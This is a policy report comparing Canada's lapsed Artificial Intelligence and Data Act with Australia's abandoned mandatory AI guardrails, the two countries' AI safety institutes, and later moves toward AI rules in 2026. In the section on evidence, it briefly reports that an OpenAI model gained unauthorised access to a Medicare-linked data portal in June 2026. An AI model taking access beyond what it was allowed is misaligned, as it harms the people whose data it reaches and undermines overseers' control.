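# Canada's and Australia's abandoned AI rules and their national AI safety institutes

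## The two decisions and the question they raise

Canada and Australia each abandoned a planned law on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2025. Each has a national AI safety institute, a government body that studies and tests AI models but cannot order companies to do anything. As of early December 2026, neither country has an AI-specific safety law in force.

Australia's government has announced new AI rules but has not yet legislated them. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced safety and security standards for companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time), along with a regulator that could impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, gives early 2027 as the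 intended date for legislating national AI standards. Canada's government has signed international statements in favour of stronger oversight, and in June 2026 it introduced a bill with duties for AI chatbot services, but it has not revived the broad AI act that lapsed in January 2025.

Did the two governments retreat from AI safety, settle on a narrower approach that could last, or pause in 2025 before introducing different rules?

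### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June 2022 | The Canadian government tables Bill C-27, which contains the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments and AI companies meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit |
| 21–22 May 2024 | At a second summit, in Seoul, Australia and Canada sign a declaration on AI safety |
| 5 September 2024 | The Australian government proposes ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI and publishes a voluntary standard beside them |
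| 12 November 2024 | Canada launches its institute |
| 6 January 2025 | The session of the Canadian Parliament ends, and AIDA lapses with it |
| 25 November 2025 | The Australian government announces its institute |
| 2 December 2025 | The Australian government publishes its National AI Plan, which relies on existing laws in place of the guardrails |
| 10 June 2026 | The Canadian government introduces Bill C-34, with duties for social media and AI chatbot services |
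| 15 July 2026 | Albanese promises mandatory national AI standards |
| 10 November 2026 | Albanese announces safety duties for frontier developers and a regulator |

The word "decision" fits Australia better than Canada. AIDA lapsed because prorogation, the formal close of a parliamentary session, ends government bills that have not passed. Canada's decision came afterwards, when the government elected in April 2025 did not revive the bill.

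The timing also differs. The Canadian institute opened eight weeks before AIDA died, so its founders could still expect a statute to go with it. Australia's institute came one week before the plan that dropped the guardrails, and from the start it was part of a policy without new AI legislation. According to the launch release, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, its job was to evaluate emerging capabilities, share information and support "timely actions" on risk.

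### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute works more like a laboratory than a regulator. Its main tool is evaluation, or structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. Testers might ask a model to break into a practice computer network or run an errand involving someone's private data. They repeat each task many times, score the results, and report their findings to ministers, regulators, the developer or institutes abroad.

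The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us* page lists joint tests with other countries. They cover how models perform across languages and the risks from AI agents (systems that act autonomously in pursuit of a goal), including data leaks, fraud and cyber threats. The page also mentions collaboration with frontier laboratories under memorandums of understanding. These are usually statements of intent that no court would enforce, so a laboratory could stop cooperating.

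The idea of a national AI safety institute comes from Britain. At the Bletchley summit, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and that governments should build a shared scientific understanding of the danger. A smaller group of governments and developers agreed that states should help test the most capable models before and after release. Few governments had staff who could do this. Britain turned an existing taskforce into the first AI safety institute, and the United States announced its own in the same week.

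AI safety institutes began as a British and American idea and became an international one at the Seoul summit. Ten countries and the European Union, again including Australia and Canada, agreed to advance the science of AI safety and have their institutes work together. Sixteen companies also made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about how they would assess and manage severe risks. Canada had already promised an institute in April 2024 and opened it that November. Australia became a founding member of the international network of institutes a year before it announced its own.

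That network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British institute is now the AI Security Institute. These name changes are weak evidence of a general retreat, though people inclined to see one will have noticed them.

### Binding rules, voluntary standards and technology-neutral law

A summit declaration commits a government politically but puts no duty on companies. To impose one, a country needs a binding rule, which here means a legal duty specific to AI, with a penalty for breach. A voluntary standard may cover the same conduct, such as testing a system before release and keeping records of the results, but companies can choose whether to follow it.

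In September 2024, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which businesses could adopt at once. It also opened a four-week consultation on mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings, meaning uses of AI that can seriously affect people's rights, health or safety. Fifteen months later, the government had abandoned the guardrails but continued its voluntary approach with a shorter document, Guidance for AI Adoption, which recommends six practices.

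Voluntary standards have some legal force. A buyer can require compliance in a contract, and a company that falsely advertises compliance may be misleading its customers, which consumer law forbids. But the companies most likely to sign up to a standard are the careful ones, which need it least.

Consumer law is an example of technology-neutral law, which applies whatever tool is used. A bank that refuses loans on racial grounds breaks anti-discrimination law whether a clerk or a model made the decision. The Australian institute names privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and anti-discrimination as the main areas of technology-neutral law relevant to AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, a chapter of the National AI Plan, cites a Treasury review that found Australians have the same consumer protections for AI products as for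 traditional ones. The chapter also describes targeted additions to the law, such as making non-consensual deepfake material a crime.

General laws can become stricter without mentioning AI. Neely explains that from 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, a decision that could significantly affect a person. The rule applies even if a human reviews the output, and it covers a twenty-year-old credit-scoring program as well as a language model.

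General law is less effective at preventing harm, and much of the dispute is about this weakness. It mostly applies after harm has occurred, when a victim brings a complaint against someone a court can identify. Little in it requires developers to test a model before release or to tell a government that the model has broken into a computer system. Defenders of general law reply that regulators already know their own sectors and that new rules have drawbacks too. Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, took that side in August 2025. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026), it recommended relying on existing technology-neutral laws rather than mandatory guardrails, to avoid discouraging innovation.

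### Three readings

The events of 2025 can be read as a retreat in which governments gave up the rules that would have constrained companies and kept the institutes, which do not. A developer that ignored AIDA or the guardrails would have broken the law, while one that ignores an institute loses some goodwill. Pressure from industry or fear of falling behind the United States would be enough to explain such a retreat, even if ministers were not cynical.

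Someone who sees the outcome as a durable settlement would say the draft rules were the mistake. They would argue that a single statute for a technology with thousands of uses was always going to be too vague on important matters and burdensome on minor ones. Sector regulators enforcing familiar laws, with an expert body to tell them what the models can do, might protect people about as well and be more likely to survive a change of government. That depends on the regulators taking action and the experts having access to the models.

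The interim reading is that governments put off legislating in 2025 until they knew what a law should say. *Keep Australians safe* gives this reading some support. Existing regulators are to report gaps in the law to the institute, and the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if it finds that more regulation is necessary. Almost any government would promise to intervene if necessary, so the promise is weak evidence by itself. The reporting arrangement is better evidence because a reported gap could lead to a bill.

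The readings need not have the same answer in both countries. Canada could have reached a settlement while Australia was only pausing.

### What would count as evidence

| Observation | If it was a retreat | If it was a settlement | If it was an interim stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institutes' budgets | Funding shrinks or runs out | Governments renew it at a steady level | Funding holds or grows, and new tasks come with it |
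| Access to models | Developers cut back and nothing follows | Developers keep cooperating by agreement | Governments turn the agreements into legal duties |
| Existing laws | Regulators bring few cases over known AI harms | Regulators bring cases and obtain remedies | Cases expose gaps that a new law then fills |
| A serious incident | Ministers order reviews and no bill follows | Existing law copes, perhaps with small amendments | Ministers bring a bill that fits the gap |

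Budgets are the easiest of these to check and the least informative. Steady funding rules out the simplest kind of retreat, in which the institutes decline, but it fits the other two readings equally well, and a government can fund an institute while ignoring its advice. Early signs suggest that the institutes are still at work. Britain and Canada recommitted their institutes to cooperation on 13 October 2026, with plans to share information on frontier risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The Australian institute is at an earlier stage. In July 2026, about eight months after the government announced the institute, Henry Fraser of the law school at Queensland University of Technology welcomed the "recent appointment" of its general manager.

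Access to models is a better test, but only when a company has a reason to refuse testers, such as when a model has done something embarrassing or a delay would make the company miss a launch. A company that expects good results has little reason to refuse them.

Enforcement matters most for the settlement reading, which depends on it. Counting cases would mislead, because a low number could mean either that regulators are idle or that harms are rare. It is better to start with documented harms and check whether a regulator had the authority to act and whether it did.

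The last of the four, the return of legislation after an incident, is probably the most telling but also the hardest to apply, partly because it is unclear what counts as a return. In *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*, Karadeglija (2026) described a rush of measures in the last two weeks of Canada's parliamentary sitting: an AI strategy, a privacy bill and the social media bill, C-34. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* argues that voluntary action by digital services "has not kept pace" with online harms. The bill would require chatbot services to reduce the risk of harmful output and put emergency measures in place for users in crisis. These would be binding rules on AI, but they would cover far less than AIDA did, so they only partly support the interim reading.

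The evidence from July 2026 is mixed. That month, a group of Australian ministers set out AI safety priorities in a joint release on the Attorney-General's Department website. Fraser's list of them includes a digital duty of care, further privacy reform, workplace safety and consumer risks such as surveillance pricing. Much of that involves fixing general law, as one would expect under a settlement. Yet a week earlier Albanese had promised a new mandatory framework, which Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* treated as a significant change of course.

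The other difficulty is that a later law does not refute the charge of retreat, since a government can back away in 2025 and be forced to return in 2026. Distinguishing a retreat from a planned interim stage requires knowing what prompted the legislation. In June 2026, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the breach until September, so its July promise cannot have been a response to it, and the promise's most detailed commitments concerned the energy and water use of data centres. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* does present the November duties as the government's answer to the breach, and Xinhua reports that Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review that the government had commissioned in September because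 of it. But Neely notes that a consultation paper from that same September already proposed safety conditions, including incident reporting, for the training of frontier models. The breach may therefore have hastened a change that officials were already preparing. The interim reading is much stronger if the institute's own findings helped to prepare that change; otherwise, the sequence looks more like a retreat that events reversed.

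For Canada, the test has to rely on promises made abroad. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported that Canada joined 19 other countries in calling for stronger oversight during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, while the United States was rejecting any push to regulate. On 9 November, Canada and five other governments signed a declaration, which the Prime Minister of Canada published as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promise to ensure strict compliance with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", backed by independent evaluation. Australia did not sign that day, and announced its own regulator the next morning. Canada has no statute that sets such standards for frontier models, and a bill to create them would be the clearest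 sign that its 2025 position was temporary.

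## What the abandoned Canadian and Australian rules would have required

If Parliament had passed AIDA in the form the Canadian government last proposed, Canada would now have a statute covering general-purpose models, although ministers would still have had to write most of the detail. The Australian government never introduced a bill, but it issued a consultation paper that described ten duties at some length and left open which law would contain them. Readers can therefore examine AIDA clause by clause, including its penalties, while the Australian paper shows only what officials had in mind in September 2024.

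### AIDA as first tabled

AIDA, Part 3 of Bill C-27, would have regulated private business. It exempted federal institutions and any product or service under the control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) merges the original wording and the later amendments into a single text, which shows how little of the first set of duties survived.

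Most of those duties applied to "high-impact" systems. The bill defined these as systems that met criteria set out in regulations, which are detailed rules that a cabinet or minister makes under an act without a further vote in Parliament, but no such regulations existed. The bill did define the harm and biased output it was meant to prevent. "Harm" meant physical or psychological harm, property damage or economic loss suffered by an individual. "Biased output" meant content, a decision, a recommendation or a prediction that disadvantaged someone, without justification, on a ground that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex.

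Anyone who designed, developed, supplied or ran an AI system in international or interprovincial trade would have been "responsible" for it and would have had to assess whether it was high-impact. If it was, they would have had to take measures against harm and bias, monitor whether those measures worked, keep records, and notify the minister if the system caused or was likely to cause material harm. Those who supplied or ran the system would also have had to publish a plain-language description of it.

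In March 2023 the Canadian government tried to explain how this would work in practice, using an example in its *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*. A university researcher publishes a model and has no obligations under AIDA. Firm A trains the model on its own data and sells the result as a high-impact system, so it must test the system, reduce the risks and document the limits. Firm B uses the system and must check that its use falls within those limits, monitor the system and publish a description of it. If someone is hurt, Firm B is liable only if it failed in its own duties.

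### The amendments of November 2023

On 28 November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent a House of Commons committee the full text of the government's amendments, which would have replaced nearly all of AIDA's operative duties. The House never voted on them. The bill was still in committee when the session ended, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022).

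The amendments put a list in place of the missing criteria. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses could reasonably fall within seven classes:

- decisions about employment, from recruitment to dismissal;
- decisions about whether to provide a service to someone, at what price and how soon;
- biometric identification without the person's consent, or biometric assessment of behaviour or state of mind;
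- the moderation and ranking of online content;
- health care and emergency services, apart from medical devices, which other law already covered;
- decisions by courts and tribunals about the people before them;
- police work.

Cabinet could add, change or delete classes by regulation. It first had to consider how severe the effects might be, who would suffer them, and whether another law already dealt with the use.

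The amendments also divided the duties by role. A company supplying a machine-learning model for use in a high-impact system had to take measures on training data and bias, and prepare a model card, a short document describing the model. Before first release, the supplier of the finished system had to assess and reduce foreseeable harms, test whether the safeguards worked, build in features for human oversight, and make sure the system stayed reliable in unusual conditions. The operator had to run its own tests, have people oversee the system, and give users a way to report problems. If it had reason to suspect serious harm, or a failure of the safeguards against it, it had to investigate. If the suspicion proved right, the operator had to send a report to the regulator and shut the system down until it had fixed the problem. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), the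 minister's department, explained that this included near misses, where only luck or outside intervention had prevented the harm.

A separate section of AIDA would have covered general-purpose systems, defined as those designed for use, or for adaptation, in many fields and for many purposes, including some that nobody had considered during development. Before first release, the supplier would have had to assess and reduce the risks of any foreseeable use, test its safeguards, provide for human oversight, and describe the system's capabilities and limits in plain language. It would also have had to make "best efforts" to ensure that the public could recognise the system's output as AI-generated. A qualified third party would then have assessed whether the supplier had met these requirements. The amendments did not require this outside assessment for high-impact systems, so on this point a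 general-purpose chatbot would have faced stricter rules than software that helps a court decide a case.

Operators of general-purpose systems would have had the same duty to stop and report. If a later change created different risks or could weaken the safeguards, the law would have treated the system as new, and the supplier would have had to repeat the pre-release steps. Any AI system that people might mistake for a human, however trivial the system, would also have had to tell them promptly that it was not one.

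### Who would have enforced AIDA, and with what penalties

Under the original bill, the industry minister would have enforced AIDA with help from an AI and Data Commissioner, a senior official whom the minister could appoint from the same department. The amendments moved investigations to the commissioner, who could demand a company's accountability framework, meaning its written rules on staff roles, risk, data and training. If the commissioner had reasonable grounds to believe that a company had broken the law or was likely to, the commissioner could audit it, enter its business premises, copy its data and test its models. The minister kept the power to order remedies, and could order a company to withdraw a high-impact or general-purpose system that posed a risk of imminent and serious harm.

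The amendments did not change the fines. Prosecutors could have proceeded by indictment, the procedure for serious charges, or by the simpler summary procedure. Amounts are in Canadian dollars, and percentages are of gross global revenue in the financial year before sentencing.

| Offence | Offender | Maximum on indictment | Maximum on summary conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaching AIDA's duties, or obstructing or misleading those enforcing them | Company | $10 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is greater | $5 million or 2%, whichever is greater |
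| | Individual | A fine at the court's discretion | $50,000 |
| Any of the three AI crimes described below | Company | $25 million or 5%, whichever is greater | $20 million or 4%, whichever is greater |
| | Individual | A fine at the court's discretion, prison for five years less a day, or both | $100,000, prison for two years less a day, or both |

A company could have defended itself against the lesser charges by showing due diligence. The three crimes required a guilty mind. The first was building or using an AI system with personal information that one knew or believed to be illegally obtained. The second was releasing a system while knowing that it was likely to cause serious injury or substantial property damage, or being reckless about that risk. The third was releasing a system with intent to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss. The second and third would have applied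 only if the harm then occurred.

AIDA allowed for administrative penalties, which a regulator can impose without a criminal trial. The bill set no amounts for these penalties, and the scheme needed regulations before it could start.

The amendments left at least one provision out of date. The offence of obstruction still applied to a person carrying out a "regulated activity", a term that the same package deleted, and it still referred to the minister instead of the commissioner. The committee could easily have fixed this, but if it hadn't, a defence lawyer could have used the error to challenge a charge.

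### Australia's guardrails

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) borrowed openly from AIDA and from the European Union's AI Act. Organisations that developed or deployed high-risk AI would have had to:

1. set up and publish a process that makes clear who is accountable for compliance;
2. identify risks and reduce them;
3. protect the system, and manage the quality and origin of its data;
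4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards;
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and intervene;
6. tell people when AI informs a decision about them, when they are dealing with AI, and when content is AI-generated;
7. give people whom the system affects a way to challenge its use or results;
8. share information about data, models and systems with other companies in the supply chain;
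9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance;
10. carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that demonstrates and certifies compliance.

An organisation would have decided whether a use was high-risk by considering possible damage to human rights, to physical or mental health and safety, to a person's legal position, to groups (including the collective rights of cultural groups), and to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. It would then have weighed how severe and widespread the damage might be. These criteria were broader than those in AIDA, which defined harm only as harm to individuals and left wider social effects for cabinet to consider when it revised the list.

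For general-purpose models, the Australian department adapted Canada's definition, which was based on what a system was designed for. The Australian version was based on what a model was capable of, so it would have covered a model whatever its maker intended. The government proposed to apply the guardrails to all such models, reasoning that nobody can foresee every use of them.

The paper offered three ways to turn the guardrails into law. Option 1 was to write them into existing regulatory regimes, one area at a time. Option 2 was a framework act, with matching amendments to existing laws. Option 3 was a new AI act for the whole economy. Option 1 would have suited general-purpose models worst, because they belong to no single sector. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety (2024), reported that it and the competition, communications and privacy regulators supported option 2 in principle.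 They wanted coordination across government that let each regulator work within its own laws.

### An employer's hiring tool

Suppose a retailer with shops across Canada buys software that scores job applications and rejects the lowest-scoring ones before anyone reads them. The software was trained on past hiring decisions and marks women down.

Under the original AIDA, it was uncertain whether this tool counted as "high-impact" because the criteria did not exist, although the companion document named employment screening as a system of interest. Under the amendments, the tool clearly fell in the first class. The seller would have had to look for bias before release, reduce it and test whether the fix worked. The retailer would have had to run further tests, publish a description of how it was using the tool and assign people to oversee it. If the seller had skipped the tests, it would have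 faced the fines in the first row of the table.

A rejected applicant could have read the description on the retailer's website, but AIDA itself would not have given her personal notice or a right to contest the result. The duty to shut down and report applied only to "serious harm", and the department's examples of this were death and bodily harm. The bill treated biased output as a separate category, so a retailer that discovered the bias could have argued that it did not have to stop using the tool. AIDA also covered only international and interprovincial trade, so an employer that built its own tool for use within one province might have fallen outside it.

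In Australia the same tool would clearly have been high-risk, because the department gave a nearly identical example, an automated service that determines whether someone is suitable for a job. It considered software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records unlikely to be high-risk. The seller, as developer, would have had to test the tool before putting it on the market. The retailer, as deployer, would have had to tell applicants that AI informed the decision and give them a way to challenge it. For applicants, the retailer's two duties are the main advantage of the Australian scheme over AIDA.

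Without either scheme, the discrimination is still unlawful in both countries, but it is hard to discover. The Government of Canada conceded that human rights commissions can offer redress but that people "may never be aware" of the bias. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources said that lawmakers wrote many existing laws on the assumption that humans make the decisions, and that applicants struggle to prove how an automated system reached its decision. Both governments cited résumé software that had disadvantaged women, and the Australian paper named Amazon, which had scrapped its tool. Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, agreed that neither Australia's laws nor its systems for enforcing them were fit for purpose.

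In this example, discrimination law already prohibited the discrimination, so the two countries gave up ways to prevent it and evidence of it. AIDA's records would have gone to the commissioner, who could have passed relevant information to the Canadian Human Rights Commission, and this might eventually have helped a complainant. The Australian privacy rule that starts on 10 December 2026 will replace a small part of guardrail 6, but it requires disclosure in a privacy policy, not direct notice to the applicant.

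### A foreign developer's general-purpose model

Now take a Californian company that offers a chatbot in both countries and sells other businesses access to the model behind it.

The original AIDA had no rules specific to general-purpose systems. Under the companion document, their developers were expected to document and address bias and harmful content, but only if the system was found to be high-impact. The amendments removed that condition. Because the bill covered systems supplied in international trade, a developer's location would not have exempted it. The developer would have needed a risk assessment, tests and an outside assessor before launching a model in Canada, and again after any upgrade that changed the risks. Regulations would have set a compliance deadline for models already on sale.

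A company that published only a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, could have argued that these duties did not apply to it. The amendments applied them to "systems" and regulated a bare model only when someone supplied it to be built into a high-impact system. The companion document had already said that an open-source model is not a complete AI system. Australia's proposal avoided this gap by applying to models directly, though the department asked for advice on how to treat open-source releases and how to stop companies from falsely labelling their releases open source.

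Under the guardrails, the Californian company would have had to disclose its data sources, keep illegal material such as child abuse imagery out of its training data, and address the risks of all foreseeable uses by its customers. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources also wanted developers of general-purpose models to test them for "emergent or potentially dangerous capabilities" through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to draw out dangerous behaviour.

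General law offers much less here than it does for the hiring tool. Privacy law governs the personal information that a developer collects, consumer law governs what it promises, and criminal law may apply to someone who misuses the model. The Australian paper acknowledged that few rules in the country dealt with the development stage, with the partial exception of preventive duties that the eSafety Commissioner had proposed under the Online Safety Act. The Canadian government thought that applying the Criminal Code to harmful uses of AI involved "some uncertainty and novelty". Nothing cited in either government's account of existing law would have required the company to test its model for dangerous capabilities before release.

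### How much of this addressed frontier risk?

AIDA's starting point was everyday harm. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada called the right to equality and freedom from discrimination the act's "cornerstone", and all seven classes describe ordinary uses of AI by employers, businesses and public bodies. None concerns a model that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Only the general-purpose duties, the duty to stop and report, the minister's power to order a withdrawal and, after the event, the crime of reckless release could have applied to such a model. The department's main example of why general-purpose systems needed special rules was synthetic media and disinformation.

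The amendments also clarified that companies would not have to demonstrate compliance during research and development, before a system reached the market. This is sensible for a start-up with a prototype, but for a frontier developer it leaves out the period when a new model is being trained or tested in the laboratory, even though some of the risk arises then.

The Australian paper was more direct, discussing catastrophic harm through weaponisation and the possibility that people could lose control of autonomous systems, though it noted that research on loss of control was limited. Guardrail 4, which included adversarial testing, is the clearest frontier provision in either scheme. Guardrails 2, 3 and 5, on risk management, security and human oversight, could have served both purposes. Guardrails 6 and 7 mostly protect people like the job applicant.

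Neither government settled on a stricter tier of rules for the most capable models. The EU's act has one, for models that pose "systemic risk". Australia asked whether to set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, and suggested 10^25 or 10^26 operations. The amendments to AIDA had no threshold, and would have treated a modest general-purpose chatbot and the most capable model in the world alike, except where regulations distinguished between them.

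### The drafting criticisms and the replies

The most common complaint about AIDA was that there was too little in it. In a March 2023 debate reproduced on openparliament.ca, the Green MP Elizabeth May called the definition of "high-impact" a tautology and asked when members would know what the bill meant. Sookman (2023), a Canadian lawyer, objected that the minister would have "unfettered discretion" over which systems to regulate, who would have duties and what the penalties would be. Because the companion document had no legal force, it did not change his mind. Another MP read the House an analysis that described AIDA as far less prescriptive than the EU's act (openparliament.ca).

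The government at first defended the gaps as flexibility, arguing that regulations could be precise, match other countries' rules and change with the technology. It later largely conceded the point about scope by adding the seven classes. Sookman's objection about content still largely held, because eight of the nine requirements that a general-purpose system had to meet before release depended at least partly on regulations that nobody had written. The exception was the duty to test the safeguards.

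Critics also disliked having one minister both promote and police the AI industry. The companion document justified this by saying that enforcement decisions would shape policy in a new field, so policy and enforcement should stay close in the early years. The amendments made a concession here too. They let the minister ask for an audit but required the commissioner to refuse, with written reasons, if there were no reasonable grounds for one. However, the commissioner remained an official in the minister's department, and if the minister appointed nobody, the commissioner's powers went to the minister. An independent agency would have addressed the complaint better.

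In an exchange on openparliament.ca, a member of the committee studying the bill reported "a great deal of unease" in industry about the missing detail and the criminal liability. Developers feared they would be held responsible for what customers did with their products. The government replied that AIDA divided duties by role, and it had already pointed out that prosecutors, not the minister, would decide whether to bring charges. Some people wanted AIDA to cover the government's own use of AI. The government answered that the Charter of Rights and an internal directive already bound federal bodies, and that AIDA would apply to systems that companies sold to police, courts and hospitals.

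In Australia the argument was about which uses of AI the rules should cover. The department preferred principles to a list because a list can sweep in harmless uses, though it asked whether businesses would find principles clear enough. Its approach relied on organisations to judge their own risk, and there was reason to doubt they would do it well. Clayton Utz's *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms* (2024) quotes the responsible minister, Ed Husic, who cited a government-commissioned index finding that 78% of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but only 29% were right. These figures support mandatory rules, but they also count against letting a company decide whether the rules apply to it.

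The proposal paper was also inconsistent about which general-purpose models it covered. In one place it confined the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, and eleven pages later it proposed to cover every general-purpose model. Read literally, the second version would have applied all ten guardrails to a small model that a student had adapted from free software. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* asked for clarity about what the term covered. The department had anticipated the problem, since it asked whether a smaller set of duties might suit some models. It also admitted that it had trouble separating developers from deployers, and asked how far a business could modify someone else's model before taking on a developer's duties.

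Some submissions accepted the case for AI-specific law. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (HTI, 2024) noted that most Australian law is technology-neutral but that this is only a default, and saw the guardrails as complementing other reforms. In *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), the Law Council of Australia said it thought the government had prepared the paper thoughtfully. Canada had responded to its critics with new legal text, whereas Australia eventually responded with the National AI Plan.

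### What the texts cannot settle

It is hard to tell from a maximum fine how often a regulator will seek one. The Government of Canada planned to spend AIDA's first years on education, guidelines and voluntary compliance, and to introduce administrative penalties only once the regime had matured. It is unclear from the texts how many auditors the commissioner would have hired, or whether a minister would have ordered a popular American chatbot off the Canadian market. A foreign company with no Canadian premises would have been hard to inspect, although the threat of losing its Canadian customers might have been enough to make it comply. Australia's plans are even less certain, because the department left enforcement and liability to depend on which legislative option the government chose.

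If AIDA had received royal assent on the day it lapsed in January 2025, its duties would have begun in January 2027 at the earliest. The Canadian government planned six months of consultation on the regulations, a year of drafting, three months of consultation on the draft and three more months before the rules took effect.

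## Canada's official record: from the bill's death to the 2026 AI strategy

The Canadian government never announced that it was giving up AIDA. The bill lapsed because the prime minister ended the parliamentary session for reasons unrelated to AI, and the next government wrote other bills. Most of the evidence of that government's intentions comes from what it did next, especially its spending and the laws it introduced.

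### How AIDA died

A Canadian bill becomes law once the House of Commons and the Senate have both passed it and it has received royal assent. In the Commons, the main hurdles are second reading, when MPs vote on the principle of the bill, and committee study, when a small group of MPs reviews the text and can amend it. Bill C-27 reached its second-reading vote on 24 April 2023, ten months after it was introduced. The Speaker had ruled that MPs should vote on AIDA separately from the privacy parts of the bill, and they passed both.

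The Commons industry committee did not hear its first witnesses until that September. By then Champagne was already promising to rewrite much of AIDA, so for two months witnesses commented on a text the government planned to change. In spring 2024 the committee began clause-by-clause review with the bill's privacy provisions, but it was delayed by an argument over a proposed tribunal for privacy appeals and never reached AIDA. Even if the committee had finished, the bill would have struggled to pass, because from late September 2024 a dispute over documents about a green technology fund took up most of the House's time.

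On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign once the Liberal Party had chosen a new leader. On his advice, the Governor General prorogued Parliament until 24 March. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session. Any government bill that has not received royal assent by then lapses, however far it has progressed, so that the next session can start with a clear agenda.

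In a new session, the Commons can vote to restore a government bill at the stage it had reached. But on 23 March, the day before MPs were due to return, the new prime minister, Mark Carney, called an election. That dissolved Parliament, so AIDA, which had never lost a vote, could return only if someone introduced it as a new bill.

### The choice not to bring it back

The Liberals, who had written AIDA, won the April 2025 election and were still in power when the new Parliament opened on 26 May. They already had the text of the 2023 amendments. More than a year later, on 15 June 2026, the government introduced Bill C-36, which according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026) would replace the main part of the country's 25-year-old privacy law for businesses. C-27 had tried to do the same, but it had also included AIDA, which the government left out of C-36.

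That omission is stronger evidence of intent than the lapse. Gowling WLG, a law firm, counts C-36 as the government's third attempt to overhaul private-sector privacy law. The first, from November 2020, died when Trudeau called an election in 2021, and the second was C-27. AIDA was part of C-27 and died with it, but only the privacy reform has come back, and parliamentary procedure can't explain the difference.

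The Liberals' failure to win a majority in April 2025 might explain some of it. AIDA had opponents who thought it too weak and others who thought it too strict, so a government with limited time might reasonably have put a less disputed bill first. The Liberals now have a majority, as MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) points out, so this explanation is weaker than it was.

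### A minister for AI

On 13 May 2025, Carney appointed Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster who had just entered Parliament, as Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. Solomon also took charge of the federal economic development agency for southern Ontario. Critics of AIDA had complained that one minister would both promote and regulate the AI industry, and the new post did not separate the two roles.

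In his first weeks, Solomon strongly favoured promoting AI. He told a conference in Ottawa in June 2025 that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation and that he would concentrate on the economic benefits, although he still wanted to protect people's data and privacy. A year later, in an interview with Soltys (2026), published as *Q&A* on the technology news site BetaKit, he defended the government's campaign to get Canadians to use AI. Asked why a government should promote one technology, Solomon compared AI to rural broadband, public broadcasting and the pencils that schools once bought for every child. Everybody "needs to have an opportunity", he said, and "we should also try to mitigate the risks". The wording of a spoken answer is weak evidence, but the order of priorities is the same as in 2025.

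At an AI conference in Montréal in September 2026, Solomon promised "a regulator with teeth" that could impose "billions of dollars in fines" on big technology companies, according to *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (McLauchlan, 2026). The same month, the government published a framework for data centres that asks companies to follow responsible development guidelines but does not require it. Solomon responded that the provinces could make stricter rules.

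### Preparing the strategy

The ministry spent much of its first year on a national AI strategy. In October 2025 the government launched what it called a national sprint, which included a 30-day public consultation. Cultural Policy Hub's *Canada’s National AI Strategy* reports more than 11,300 respondents. A 28-member expert task force advised the government alongside the consultation, and officials also gathered views at events, including a summit on AI and culture in Banff.

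Thirty days is a short time to consult on a subject this wide. The previous government had planned to spend six months consulting on AIDA's regulations alone. Despite the short consultation, the strategy came out on 4 June 2026 "after months of delay", according to *PM Carney government’s AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026).

### Jobs, adoption and sovereignty

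In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy: AI for All* (2026), the Government of Canada argues that the country is good at AI research but slow to use the results. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Among small and medium-sized firms, the figure was about 8%, compared with 26% in Germany. According to the strategy, people will not use a technology they distrust, so the government must build trust first, and adoption and growth will follow.

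Under the strategy, the government wants 60% of businesses to be using AI by 2034, five times the present share. By 2031 it wants to have helped create up to 250,000 jobs through AI adoption, plus up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and placements for young people. Half of those 90,000 would come through two existing programmes, one for student placements and one for summer jobs. The government also hopes for a 3% rise in national output, worth nearly C$200 billion.

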